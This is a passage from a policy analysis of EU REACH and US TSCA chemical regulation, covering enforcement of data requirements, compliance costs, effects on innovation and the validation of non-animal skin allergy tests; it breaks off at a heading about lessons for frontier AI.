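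ECHA issued 206 decisions cancelling registrations in 2025, but its report links them to matters such as companies that no longer exist and EU sanctions. REACH gives the agency no express power to withdraw a registration just because a later check finds the data inadequate. The Commission had planned to add that power in a revision of REACH, which it abandoned in April 2026. For now, "no data, no market" applies only weakly to a company that submits inadequate data, though it applies fully to one that leaves required data out.

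The *Esso Raffinage* case made the procedure slower but fairer. In 2012 ECHA ordered the French oil company Esso Raffinage to test a substance for harm to the foetus in a second animal species. Esso sent other information instead and argued that it made the test unnecessary. In 2015 ECHA told the French authorities by letter that Esso was in breach. Esso sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the letter. Germany appealed, but the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in January 2021.

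The courts held that a company ordered to run a test may submit a lawful substitute, which ECHA must then assess. If the substitute is inadequate, ECHA must adopt a new formal decision, with the usual comments and consultation, before national authorities can punish the company. This protects a company that has found a better way to answer the question without animals, but it also gives a company that only wants more time a second chance to submit a weak argument. The judgment settled that ECHA, not 27 national authorities, decides whether the science is good enough, which is probably worth some delay.

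### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a company can save an amount *C* by skipping a required test, and the authorities will catch it with probability *p*. If they do, it has to run the test after all and pay a fine *F*. Skipping the test therefore costs it *p*(*C* + *F*) on average, while obeying the law costs *C*. A company that cares only about money will obey if

*p*(*C* + *F*) > *C*, or *F* > *C*(1 − *p*)/*p*

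For a test that costs €100,000, the necessary fines are as follows:

| Chance of being caught | Fine needed, as a multiple of *C* | Fine needed for a €100,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | €1.9 million |
| 20% | 4 | €400,000 |
| 50% | 1 | €100,000 |

Raising the checking target from 5% to 20% therefore cut the fine needed for deterrence by almost four-fifths, at least on paper. By the same formula, fines that only equal the cost of the test achieve little because they would deter only companies with at least an even chance of being caught.

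The chance of being caught is higher than the checking target for a company with an obviously bad dossier, because ECHA looks for those, and lower for a company whose read-across looks plausible, because an expert might check the dossier and still accept the argument. In 2015 ECHA also began publishing a list of planned checks so that companies could improve their dossiers before the formal process started. This must have produced some quick improvements, but it also allowed a company to leave a gap alone until its substance appeared on the list and then fix it without risking a fine.

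Delay alone can save a company money. If the company can earn 5% a year on its money, a €100,000 test run ten years late costs only about €61,000 in today's terms. Without a fine, it would gain about €39,000 by waiting, even if it knew ECHA would eventually catch it.

The power to stop sales would deter companies far more than a modest fine. Suppose a substance earns the company €1 million a year, and the authorities withdraw its registration until the company supplies the missing study, which takes six months. The company loses €500,000, which is more than the €400,000 needed to deter it at a 20% chance of being caught. The regulator doesn't have to prove how much the company saved, and the company has a strong incentive to finish the study quickly. But stopping sales also hurts customers, including those who have no other supplier, so authorities may be reluctant to do it.

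None of this works on a company that believes its dossier is fine. In Hammon's account, many of the failures came from companies that did not know what they had to do, and a larger fine would have changed their behaviour only if they had heard about it. Clearer rules and an early letter from ECHA would probably help more than a threat with these companies. The German studies can't show what share of bad dossiers are deliberate, because they recorded what was missing but not why.

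### Compared with having no requirement

The strongest evidence for a data requirement is how much easier it makes it for a regulator to demand data. Under the old American law, the EPA had to justify each testing rule, and it required tests on fewer than 200 existing chemicals in almost 30 years. ECHA only has to show that required data is missing or inadequate, and it issued 1,198 decisions in five years. Some of those decisions will have led to better paperwork rather than new tests, but the difference is still very large.

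The authorities also use some of the data to control chemicals. After it received the missing information in 2025, ECHA recommended that member states consider further measures in more than 15% of cases. Relying largely on company dossiers, it screened 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes, or moved into that range, in 2024, and found 18 that might need an official hazard classification or a restriction.

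It is harder to show how much the data improved. Before REACH, a European survey of high-volume substances found a full basic set of data for only 14% of them. In the German studies, an average of 31% of entries for such substances met the requirements, as did an unknown share of the entries the studies couldn't decide on. But the survey counted substances with a complete set, the German average counts single entries, and REACH requires more tests, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the improvement. Companies also filed many studies they had done before REACH. Getting these out of company archives was useful, but the law didn't cause companies to do them.

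The argument against the requirement is that it let companies appear to have done the work. Musu worried mainly about workers, who rely on safety data sheets that manufacturers prepare partly from the information in the dossier. If the dossier understates a hazard, the sheet may recommend the wrong gloves or too little ventilation. Workers might be careful with a substance that has no data because they are unsure of its hazards, but a registration number and a complete-looking sheet could make them less careful. In the 2015 screening, 266 of the 1,814 dossiers had no assessment of environmental exposure even though the substance's hazards made one compulsory, and all of those substances were legally on sale.

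Britain let companies carry over their EU registrations and supply the full information later. At the end of 2025, most of the dossiers its regulator held still contained little data, so the regulator concentrated its compliance checks on the few new substances. It could not usefully check the rest, even though most of the studies were in the EU's files.

On balance, REACH did clearly better than the systems without a general data requirement, even though a large share of companies did not fully comply. A false impression of safety is a real harm, but the German researchers could expose it only because the law had made companies file their claims and their justifications for missing data. The improvement also depended on someone checking the files. If ECHA had kept checking only the original 5% and never followed up, a company with a weak waiver would have had little reason to replace it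 with a study.

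## What the requirements cost and who paid

In October 2003 the European Commission (2003) forecast that REACH's direct costs to the chemical industry would be about €2.3 billion over 11 years. A draft it had published earlier that year would have cost over €10 billion more. Companies spent about €2.3 billion to meet the first two registration deadlines alone, in 2010 and 2013.

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) breaks the forecast down into €1.25 billion for testing, €500 million for registration work, €300 million for fees, €250 million for safety data sheets and €100 million for authorisation, less a €100 million saving on new substances below one tonne. Estimates for all the costs of implementing REACH ranged from €2.8 billion over 11 years to €5.2 billion over 15.

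Others expected higher direct costs. The consultancy Ecofys reviewed 36 studies and considered €4 billion the best estimate, the news service edie reported. Ecofys differed from the Commission mainly on how soon companies could replace laboratory tests with computer models. A Tufts University study, also covered by edie, put the direct cost at €3.5 billion and the cost to companies that use chemicals at 1.5 times that amount.

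### The forecast and the bill

The table compares the forecast for each group of substances, in 2011 prices, with the Commission's later estimates. The forecast for 2013 is the €1.7 billion expected for the first two deadlines minus the €1.15 billion expected for 2010.

| Deadline | Tonnes a year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Over 1,000 | €1.15 billion | €2.1 billion |
| 2013 | 100 to 1,000 | About €0.55 billion | €0.46 billion |
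| 2018 | 10 to 100 | €0.58 billion | Up to €1.14 billion |
| 2018 | 1 to 10 | €0.30 billion | €0.23 billion |

The later estimates are all imprecise. The 2010 figure comes from an industry survey and could be anywhere from €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. Consultants extrapolated the 2013 figure from 86 companies' answers. The 2018 figures are projections made before the deadline, and the larger one is a worst case.

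The European Commission puts the total cost of the first two deadlines at €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion and describes the overrun as about 35%. That is correct for the lower figure, but the higher one is 53% over the forecast. The lower figure excludes payments between companies for existing test results, which cost the buyer money but not the industry as a whole. It is the fairer comparison because the forecast also excludes these payments, but the amount deducted for them, 11% of registration costs, is an assumption.

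All of the overrun came from the 2010 deadline. The Commission gives two reasons. Companies had to pay to organise data sharing, which the original proposal did not require. They also used computer models less than the Commission had expected, as Ecofys had warned, though they partly made up for this by using more read-across.

The recorded cost would have been higher if companies had supplied everything the law required. Between 2009 and 2016, ECHA demanded 1,907 further results on the most important endpoints, at an estimated cost of €200 million, or about €105,000 each. ECHA had not yet checked most dossiers, and many of those had gaps too.

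### What companies paid for

According to the European Commission, the €459 million for the 2013 deadline consisted of €248 million for registration, €109 million for safety data sheets and €101 million for testing and information. Testing was 22% of the total, compared with more than half in the forecast.

This makes REACH look more bureaucratic than it was. "Registration" includes fees, consultants, staff time and meetings with other registrants, but also letters of access, which companies buy to use someone else's test results. A company that paid its share of an animal study this way would have recorded the expense under registration. The survey therefore can't separate spending on evidence from spending on administration. It does show that ECHA's fees were a small part of the cost, at 14% for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Safety data sheets cost about €36,000 per substance,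 nearly twice the forecast.

The chemical industry bore most of these costs. Only about 20% of companies raised their prices in response to the 2013 deadline, and 64% of the small firms in a separate consultation said they could not pass on any of the costs. Taxpayers contributed too. From 2007 to 2016, ECHA received €225 million from the EU budget, in addition to the €581 million it collected in fees and charges, partly from companies outside the EU.

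Companies also had expenses beyond registration. In 2015, applying for authorisation to keep using a listed substance cost companies about €120,000 per use, about half as much as in 2013. Nine restrictions adopted during the review period cost about €170 million a year, mostly because companies had to switch to more expensive alternatives. That is not much less than the €209 million a year that the original forecast implied in total.

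### Small firms and small volumes

The average cost of registering a substance hardly depended on how much of it a company sold:

| Tonnes a year | Small and medium-sized companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | €86,733 | €80,619 |
| 100 to 1,000 | €63,723 | €88,603 |
| 10 to 100 | €73,250 | €69,839 |

Registration under REACH would have cost a small company €87 per tonne of one year's output if it sold 1,000 tonnes a year, and €7,325 per tonne if it sold 10. At €10 a kilogram, the company selling 10 tonnes would have spent 73% of a year's revenue on registration. REACH requires fewer tests at low tonnages, but the total cost fell far less than in proportion to tonnage.

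It is less clear that small firms paid more than large ones for the same substance. The European Commission writes that small firms' costs were 5% to 25% higher, but in its own table they were 28% lower in the middle band. Small firms did have less capacity for the work. Only 17% had a dedicated REACH unit, compared with 33% of large firms.

After the 2013 deadline, substance withdrawals also affected 36% of small and medium-sized companies, compared with 25% of large ones. Among companies that withdrew a substance themselves, 47% of the smaller ones and 35% of the large ones did so because of registration costs. Most substances withdrawn for economic reasons were speciality chemicals with low volumes and thin margins. Italian dye makers, some of which sell hundreds of dyes in small quantities, warned before the 2018 deadline that registration might put them out of business.

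About 32% of formulators, the companies that mix chemicals into products such as paints, lost a substance because a supplier withdrew it, but only 5% of end users did. Most found another supplier or another substance, and the European Commission found no evidence of major harm to the EU as a whole. Some withdrawals were a success for the law, because companies dropped substances with worrying hazards.

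The Commission had expected the market to become more concentrated as companies cut their product ranges. The evidence that it did is mostly opinion. Among small firms, 22% named loss of business to large companies as an important indirect cost. To show that REACH made the market more concentrated, researchers would need to compare market shares before and after REACH, and separate its effect from those of the 2008 financial crisis and changes in energy prices.

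### Did REACH slow innovation?

In a 2015 survey for the Commission, 35% of responding firms said the requirements had reduced their capacity to innovate, while 11% said they had increased it. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work, at least temporarily, and about 35% reported that products took longer to reach the market. But about a quarter had increased their research and development, and 23% had launched products or services using knowledge they gained from compliance.

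These answers are good evidence of what companies did with their staff, but weaker evidence of the overall effect. Respondents knew the Commission was reviewing the law, and many had an interest in lighter rules. A company that dropped a research project can't know whether it would have succeeded. Companies that benefited from a competitor's withdrawal may not have attributed the benefit to REACH.

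Data on outcomes look better. Companies registered 1,745 new substances in about nine years, about 195 a year, and the number rose steadily. ECHA saw no sign that REACH had worsened the earlier trend, but warned that figures from before and after REACH are hard to compare because the old rules covered much smaller quantities. Counting registrations also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation and leaves out substances that companies never developed.

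In one economic model, registration costs reduced the EU's chemical exports by an estimated 0.01% of their value. The EU's share of the world market fell much more, but that decline began about ten years before REACH, and expensive energy and growth in Asia explain much of it. The model lacked a reliable estimate of what would have happened without REACH, so the true effect could be larger. Still, the result makes it unlikely that registration costs alone seriously damaged exports.

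CERRE counts chemicals among the sectors in which strict rules helped European firms by rewarding what they were already good at. But only 3% of companies surveyed in 2015 thought REACH had helped them open markets outside the EU, and other countries often require different tests. CERRE also finds reasonable evidence from environmental law that regulation redirects innovation, but considers it more controversial whether regulation makes firms more productive overall. REACH did redirect some research. When the authorities listed a substance as of very high concern, 30% of affected companies began looking for an alternative formulation and 9% tried to develop new substances. In another survey, 35% of companies had replaced at least one substance with an alternative that later raised concerns of its own.

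### A hundred billion euros of benefits

The Commission estimated the benefits at €50 billion for human health over 30 years and up to €50 billion for the environment over 25 years, far more than the costs. But these are forecasts from 2003 and 2005, and the 2018 review repeated them without a new calculation.

The health estimate came from an illustrative scenario, not a count of illnesses REACH had prevented. The environmental estimate assumed that REACH would reduce the costs of chemical pollution by 10%, according to the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau (2006). If the benefit is proportional to the reduction, a cut of about 1% would be worth €5 billion, roughly the top of the Commission's range for total costs. So REACH could be worthwhile even if the environmental estimate was ten times too high, but nobody has measured whether it achieved a 1% cut.

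A similar problem affects a study that found €10 of benefits for every euro spent on registering substances in quantities of one to ten tonnes. It assumed that each substance that companies identified as hazardous to health would mean one fewer case of disease a year. That may be reasonable, but a study of benefits should find out how much disease is prevented.

The benefits are hard to measure. Companies have records of what they spent on testing, but not of which workers stayed healthy because of it. A cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several causes, and workplace safety laws and the decline of some dangerous industries were reducing exposure at the same time. By one estimate, chemical laws helped save up to €1.87 billion in the costs of occupational skin disease, but that estimate covers 2004 to 2013, and REACH only took effect in 2007.

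The best figures are for restrictions, because each one covers a known substance and use. The European Commission estimates that the nine restrictions bring benefits of more than €380 million a year, over twice their cost. But about €350 million of this comes from a single restriction, on chromium VI in leather, which should prevent around 10,800 new allergies a year. For most of the others, the totals include the costs but not the main benefits. For example, restricting PFOA and related substances costs about €67 million a year, or €1,649 for each of the 40,900 kilograms kept out of the environment, and nobody has estimated the benefit in money. The totals therefore don't show that each of the nine was worth its cost.

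### Waiting for the EPA

In the United States, the main complaint is about time. Before the 2016 reform, the EPA let about 80% of new chemicals go ahead without a finding. The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* therefore describes the duty to make a finding for every new chemical as a roughly fivefold increase in the agency's workload.

The law gives the agency 90 days to complete a review and lets it extend that to 180. The Government Accountability Office's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that the agency typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The share that took more than 180 days ranged from 53% to 90%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

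*The TSCA Backlog* (2026), from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, lists 453 new chemicals under EPA review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) gives a backlog of 571 on June 1, a count that seems to include requests for exemptions. That was down from 584 in January but slightly above the EPA's own total of 564 in April 2025, so the agency had made no real progress in a year. In fiscal 2024 it closed 216 notices, including 34 that companies withdrew. At that rate it would need about two years to clear the 453, even if no more arrived.

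Companies are responsible for part of the delay. In April 2025, the agency was waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order on 136 of the 427 notices under review.

Delay can cost a company more than testing. If a chemical would earn $1 million a year and its patent expires on a fixed date, a two-year delay costs the company $2 million. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed, 16 reported delays and 10 said the review process had affected them financially. GAO did not verify their accounts, and the sample was too small to represent the industry. Six manufacturers complained that the process favoured existing chemicals over new ones. Delay also harms the public when the new chemical is safer than the existing one.

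Companies now submit far fewer notices. The EPA received 413 in fiscal 2018, 202 in 2019 and 192 in 2024. The American Chemistry Council blames the 2016 law, and long reviews may well have discouraged companies, but the counts do not show why submissions fell.

From mid-2016 to April 2025, the EPA allowed 777 new chemicals without restrictions and 1,001 with them. It blocked 23 others, though a court overturned nine of the orders blocking them. Some of the 1,001 would probably have gone on sale without restrictions under the old law. Nobody can judge whether the reviews were worth the delay without knowing how much harm the restrictions prevented.

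### Whose predictions were right

The Commission was right that the industry could afford REACH, but its forecast of direct costs was too low. Its later estimates for all the deadlines add up to about €3.9 billion, or €3.5 billion after deducting 11% for payments between companies. Its original forecast was €2.6 billion in 2011 prices. Converted to the same prices, the Tufts estimate would be about €4 billion and the Ecofys estimate €4.5 billion. Tufts came closest if the 2018 projections were about right, and including the missing tests would bring the total even closer to the Tufts figure.

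Industry was right about small-volume chemicals and the burden on small firms, and American companies have good reason to complain about delay. Predictions of wider economic damage were much less accurate. *Europe's Global REACH*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market American think tank, warned that REACH would cost billions and reduce innovation, and that its benefits would be "insignificant if not negative" because economic decline is a greater danger to people. REACH did cost billions, but the decline attributable to registration seems to have been tiny. Neither the predicted harm to innovation nor the €100 billion in benefits that supporters promised has been proven.

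## Did the requirements produce better science or more paperwork?

The EU also wanted REACH to improve toxicology. As Stoykova notes, one of the law's purposes is to promote alternatives to animal tests. If REACH produced better science, toxicologists should now have new methods that predict harm at least as well as the old ones, researchers should be able to reuse the data that companies filed, and regulators should have made decisions they would not otherwise have made.

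The record on new methods is good, but only for a few relatively simple kinds of harm. Skin allergy is the most relevant, because regulators came to accept mechanistic evidence for it in place of an animal test.

### From a molecule to a rash

For decades, companies tested whether a chemical causes skin allergies by exposing guinea pigs to it, waiting a few weeks, exposing them again and looking for redness. In a later test, the local lymph node assay, technicians put the chemical on the ears of mice and measure how fast cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. If the cells multiply at least three times as fast as in untreated mice, the chemical counts as a sensitiser, meaning it can cause an allergy.

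Immunologists already knew something about why this happens. In the 1930s, Karl Landsteiner and John Jacobs found that the chemicals that sensitised guinea pigs tended to be the ones reactive enough to bond to proteins. In 2012 the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that sets international standards for chemical tests, published a full "adverse outcome pathway" for skin allergy, as IIVS's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitization (Based on OECD TG 497)* recounts. An adverse outcome pathway is an agreed description of the steps from a chemical's first reaction in the body to the harm it causes. For skin allergy, the steps are:

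1. The chemical penetrates the skin and bonds to proteins.
2. Skin cells switch on protective genes and release inflammatory signals.
3. Dendritic cells, which alert the immune system to foreign material, carry the altered proteins to a lymph node.
4. T cells that recognise the altered proteins multiply. The next time the person touches the chemical, these cells cause a rash.

The mouse test measures the fourth step. Laboratories can measure the other three without animals:

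| Step | Test | What the laboratory measures | Positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonding to proteins | DPRA | How much of two synthetic protein fragments the chemical uses up in a day | More than 6.38% on average |
| Response of skin cells | KeratinoSens | Light from human skin cells altered to glow when a protective gene switches on | At least 1.5 times the normal level |
| Activation of dendritic cells | h-CLAT | Two markers on the surface of similar human cells | One marker at 150% of normal or the other at 200% |

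The OECD adopted DPRA and KeratinoSens as test guidelines in 2015 and h-CLAT in 2016. OECD countries accept each other's results from tests that follow a guideline, so a company doesn't have to repeat the test for every market.

### Rules for combining the tests

Regulators did not consider any one of these tests good enough to replace animal testing. Experts could judge all three results together, but they might disagree. An OECD expert group that began work in 2018 therefore evaluated "defined approaches", which fix in advance both the tests and the rule for interpreting their results. The OECD published the rules in June 2021 as *Guideline No. 497*.

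Under the simplest rule, the result shared by at least two of the three tests decides the classification. Suppose a fragrance ingredient uses up 30% of the protein fragments, has no effect on the skin cells and activates the dendritic-like cells at 50 micrograms per millilitre. Two tests are positive, so the ingredient counts as a sensitiser. If one of the positive results had been too close to its threshold, the classification would have been "inconclusive".

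Another rule also estimates how strong a sensitiser the chemical is. It gives up to three points for DPRA, up to three for h-CLAT and one if software predicts an allergy from the molecule's structure. A total of six or seven means the chemical is a strong sensitiser, two to five means it is a weaker one, and zero or one means it is not classified. The fragrance ingredient would get two points from each laboratory test. If the software also predicted an allergy, the ingredient would score five and count as a weaker sensitiser.

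Nicole Kleinstreuer, a toxicologist at the US National Institutes of Health, called the OECD's non-animal skin sensitisation guideline the first of its kind intended to replace animal tests completely, according to CosmeticsDesign's *OECD non-animal skin sensitisation guideline a ‘landmark’ move* (2021). In 2025 and 2026 the OECD added methods for estimating the dose that risk assessors use to calculate a safe level of exposure.

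### Agreement with mice and with people

The expert group compared the methods' results with mouse results for 168 chemicals and human results for about 65. The human results come from patch tests that researchers have run on healthy volunteers since the 1940s (Allen, Germolec and colleagues, 2024). The table uses figures from the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of sensitisers and non-sensitisers that a method classifies correctly.

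| Method | Human sensitisers caught | Harmless chemicals cleared (human data) | Balanced accuracy, human data | Balanced accuracy, mouse data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | 94% | 22% | 58% | – |
| DPRA alone | 82% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Two out of three, all chemicals | 83% | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| Two out of three, conclusive results only | 89% | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Points system, all chemicals | 93% | 55% | 74% | 80% |

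The mouse test agreed poorly with the human data because it flagged most of the chemicals that had not sensitised the volunteers. If the experts had judged the new methods only by their agreement with the mouse test, the methods would have scored higher for repeating its false positives.

But the mouse test missed only 6% of the chemicals that had sensitised people, while the two-out-of-three rule missed 17%, or 11% when it gave a conclusive result. A regulator who worried mainly about missed hazards could reasonably prefer the mouse test. The points system caught almost as many sensitisers as the mouse test and cleared more of the harmless chemicals.

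The figures for harmless chemicals are also very uncertain. The percentages imply that the mouse test cleared two out of nine and that the two-out-of-three rule cleared nine out of 11. The 95% confidence intervals run from 3% to 60% for the mouse test and from 48% to 98% for the rule. The rule is probably better at recognising harmless chemicals, but the sample is too small to tell by how much.

Combining the tests helped less than one might expect. Separately, they caught 82%, 71% and 87% of the human sensitisers. If their errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have caught

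(0.82 × 0.71 × 0.87) + (0.82 × 0.71 × 0.13) + (0.82 × 0.29 × 0.87) + (0.18 × 0.71 × 0.87) = 90%

The actual figure was 83%, about the same as for DPRA alone, so the tests must often have failed on the same chemicals. One likely reason is that some chemicals become sensitisers only after the body or the air has changed them, and laboratory tests reproduce this poorly. The mouse data included 29 chemicals suspected of working this way. The two-out-of-three rule missed four of them and was inconclusive for six, while the points system identified all 29.

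The main advantage of the two-out-of-three rule over DPRA alone may be that it can leave a chemical unclassified when the evidence is weak. It did so for 34 of the 168 chemicals and was more accurate on the rest.

A later comparison was less encouraging. *Generation of novel in chemico in vitro skin sensitisation data* (2023), from Lhasa Limited, which makes one of the prediction programs, reports that several defined approaches agreed with mouse results for 75% to 83% of chemicals but with human results for only 37% to 67%. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to keep checking the methods on new chemicals.

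### The cosmetics ban and the change to REACH

All three tests came from companies that sold cosmetics or their ingredients. Procter & Gamble developed DPRA, the fragrance company Givaudan developed KeratinoSens, and the Japanese companies Kao and Shiseido developed h-CLAT. Such companies had a strong commercial reason to find alternatives to animal tests, because the EU decided in 2003 to ban animal testing for cosmetics in stages. From March 2009 nobody could test cosmetic ingredients on animals in the EU. The EU also banned the sale of cosmetics with ingredients that companies had tested on animals elsewhere to comply with its cosmetics rules. This sales ban applied to most kinds of test from 2009. From March 2013 it also applied to the tests that were hardest to replace, including those for skin allergy and reproductive toxicity.

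The chemical industry contributed too. According to Speciality Chemicals Magazine, the work of developing and validating the three-test strategy with BASF took ten years.

Until 2016, REACH still treated the mouse test as the standard test for skin allergy. That year the EU changed the law's annexes to make non-animal tests the default, allowing animal tests only if the other methods were unsuitable or gave inadequate results. Eurogroup for Animals' *Alternatives to animal testing widely used* credits this change, which also covered skin and eye irritation, with a clear increase in the use of non-animal tests. ECHA counted 67 laboratory studies of skin allergy in dossiers in 2016 and 1,322 in 2019. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *‘Important milestone’* (2021) reports that ECHA published advice in October 2021 on using the new OECD guideline under REACH.

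Scientists had described the pathway and validated tests for its first three steps before the EU made such tests the default, so REACH did much more to spread these tests than to create them.

### No equivalent for reproductive toxicity

A chemical can harm reproduction by damaging sperm, disturbing hormones or interfering with a limb's growth during the few days when it forms. Toxicologists can describe some of these pathways, but a substance that passes tests for those may still do harm through another. Even animal tests can miss such harm. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in people and rabbits but mostly not in rats, which is one reason regulators ask for tests in a second species.

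The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) describes replacing animal tests for reproductive toxicity and repeated exposure as "highly challenging". The Commission expects future assessments without animals to depend mostly on understanding the mechanisms of toxicity. But laboratory methods provide different information from animal tests, so regulators would first have to agree on a new framework for deciding whether a combination of laboratory results provides enough protection. The Commission lists this framework among its long-term actions, though it promises to start work on it immediately.

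Companies have used more animals than the 2.6 million the Commission originally forecast for all REACH tests. *REACH out-numbered! The future of REACH and animal numbers* (2023) estimates that tests of reproductive toxicity, developmental toxicity and repeated exposure alone had used about 2.9 million by December 2022, and that tests planned or under way would use another 1.3 million.

Enforcement caused part of this increase. ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) explains that the database now contains more animal studies of long-term effects, mainly because the agency rejected companies' substitutes and ordered tests. These studies are more than paperwork because they can reveal unknown hazards, but they use the old methods, and stricter enforcement leads to more such studies.

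### Old studies and borrowed results

Companies filled many dossiers with evidence they already had. Of the experimental studies in the database in 2022, 53% dated from before REACH. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives* (2026), a summary of ECHA's figures up to July 2025, still puts the share at about half. Companies relied on experiments for 31.9% of the required information and on substitutes for 36.7%:

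| Substitute | Share of required information |
|---|---|
| Read-across from a similar substance | 24.4% |
| Data waivers | 6.4% |
| Several pieces of evidence combined | 3.2% |
| Computer predictions from a molecule's structure | 2.7% |

ECHA's *Third report under Article 117(3) of REACH* (2017) found that companies had used read-across, which means borrowing a result from a similar substance, for at least one endpoint on 63% of 6,290 substances. This can be good science, because a valid study from 1995 doesn't need repeating, but many companies had not justified their read-across properly.

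Newer studies seem to rely less on animals, at least for simple endpoints. Between 2022 and 2025, 89.4% of new studies of skin irritation used laboratory methods instead of animals. Companies still submitted some animal studies of skin allergy, mostly because the substance's physical properties made laboratory tests unsuitable or the laboratory results were inconclusive. New substances may not generate many studies of long-term effects. Companies registered only 424 new substances that required hazard information in those three years, compared with 889 in the previous three. Of the 424, 74% were in the lowest tonnage band, where the law requires the fewest tests.

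The heavy use of read-across, a legal shortcut that had depended largely on expert opinion, also led to research on how to do it properly. *Managing evidence in food safety and nutrition* reports that ECHA published a framework for assessing read-across arguments after the 2010 and 2013 deadlines showed how much companies relied on them. An EU-funded project, EU-ToxRisk, worked through eight case studies with companies and regulators.

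### What researchers learned from the pooled data

REACH brought together studies that had been scattered among company archives. ECHA published the main results, but not in a form that computers could easily analyse, so a group at Johns Hopkins University wrote software to extract them. *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)* (Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues, 2018) used data on 9,801 substances to measure how often a repeated animal test gave the same result. Companies had repeated some tests excessively, putting each of two chemicals into rabbits' eyes more than 90 times.

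When a guinea pig test found that a chemical caused skin allergy, repeating the test gave the same result only 70% of the time. For skin irritation in rabbits, the figure was 68%. These results give a realistic standard for new methods, because a laboratory test can't be expected to match animal tests more often than repeated animal tests match each other.

Luechtefeld and colleagues then automated read-across. They described each molecule by a list of structural features, such as particular atoms and rings, and measured the similarity of molecules *A* and *B* as

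*S*(*A*, *B*) = (features in both) / (features in at least one)

If *A* has 100 features, *B* has 90 and they share 80, the similarity is 80/110, or 73%. The simple version of the model estimated a chemical's hazard from its similarity to the closest toxic chemical and the closest harmless one. It correctly identified about 80% of toxic chemicals but only 50% to 75% of harmless ones, depending on the hazard.

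A more elaborate version described each chemical with 222 numbers, including its similarity to chemicals with other hazards and any other hazards it was already known to have. For example, a chemical that burns skin will probably damage eyes. The table compares this version's balanced accuracy with that of a repeated animal test.

| Hazard | Repeated animal test | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by mouth | 92% | 90% |
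| Poisoning through the skin | 78% | 92% |
| Skin irritation | 75.5% | 86% |
| Eye irritation | 83.5% | 84% |
| Skin allergy (guinea pigs) | 82.5% | 88% |

*Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports that, across the six most-used tests, the model averaged 87% and repeated animal tests averaged 81%. This was impressive for a program that needs no laboratory, but it doesn't show that the model predicts harm to people better than animal tests do. The model was trained on official hazard classifications, which rested largely on animal tests, so it could reproduce the errors in those tests.

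Some of those classifications had themselves come from read-across. If a company classified one solvent as an irritant only because a similar solvent was one, a model that makes the same inference will be scored as correct even if the solvent is not an irritant. Luechtefeld and colleagues also compared the model and the animal tests on different sets of chemicals. Most of the chemicals retested in animals were harmless, while most of those used to test the model for eye irritation were harmful. On the eye irritation set, the model classified 98% of all chemicals correctly but only 70% of the harmless ones.

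Mike Rasenberg, ECHA's head of computational assessment, called the study "a good initiative" but warned that "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer", as Food Packaging Forum's *Computational method outperforms animal tests* reports. The study's nine hazards did not include cancer or reproductive toxicity, where replacing a test would save the most animals.

Other scientists also could not simply download the data and models to check the result. ECHA did not allow the researchers to republish its data, so they could share the database only with collaborators, and the models became part of a commercial product. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* reports that Australia nevertheless included the method in its new chemicals legislation.

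### Few decisions to show for the data

The EU adopted at most 39 restrictions under REACH between 2011 and July 2026, while ECHA's 2023 analysis alone covered 12,439 registered substances. One restriction can cover a group of chemicals, so the number of restricted substances is larger. The count also doesn't show how many restrictions depended on data that companies supplied only because REACH required it. The restriction on chromium VI in leather, which has by far the largest estimated benefit, probably didn't depend on such data, because dermatologists had known for decades from their patients that chromium causes allergies.

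Restrictions are also a narrow measure of the data's usefulness. Dossiers can lead to a new hazard label or safer handling in a factory, and it is useful to find that a substance needs no further action. Still, the data should have led to more decisions by now. Poor and outdated dossiers are part of the reason, but SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that ECHA also cites the growing workload of its scientific committees. More data would do little to reduce that workload.

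### Why skin allergy and not reproduction

Skin allergy got a replacement for animal testing but reproductive toxicity did not, although REACH required data on both. REACH required the main reproductive studies only at higher tonnages. The cosmetics ban covered both from 2013. Luechtefeld and colleagues had EU funding, and the EU has spent close to €1.5 billion on alternatives to animal testing over two decades, though the Commission does not divide this sum by endpoint.

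The Commission's explanation is the most convincing, that scientists already understood how skin allergy develops. They knew which steps to measure, and there were few enough for three tests to cover most of them. Two endpoints are too few to prove this, and they also differed in other ways. Researchers could check the allergy tests against decades of results from human volunteers, but nobody could ethically run the equivalent experiment on pregnant women.

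Understanding the mechanism was not enough to produce a test, though. Landsteiner and Jacobs published their work about 70 years before companies had a practical test based on it. The ban probably shortened the remaining delay, because it threatened the sales of the companies that went on to develop the tests. This gives some support to the technology-forcing argument, but only where the science was nearly ready.

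The duty to supply data seems to have contributed less to the creation of new methods, because a company could meet it with an old study, data from similar chemicals (read-across) or an ordinary animal test. The duty became a strong incentive to use the new allergy tests only in 2016, when the EU made them the default.

The EU could not safely have done the same for reproductive toxicity, because regulators would have lost the animal data without an adequate substitute. Even for cosmetic ingredients, the ban did not entirely end animal testing. Stoykova points out that REACH can still require an animal test on the same ingredient to protect the workers who handle it.

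## What carries over from chemicals to frontier AI

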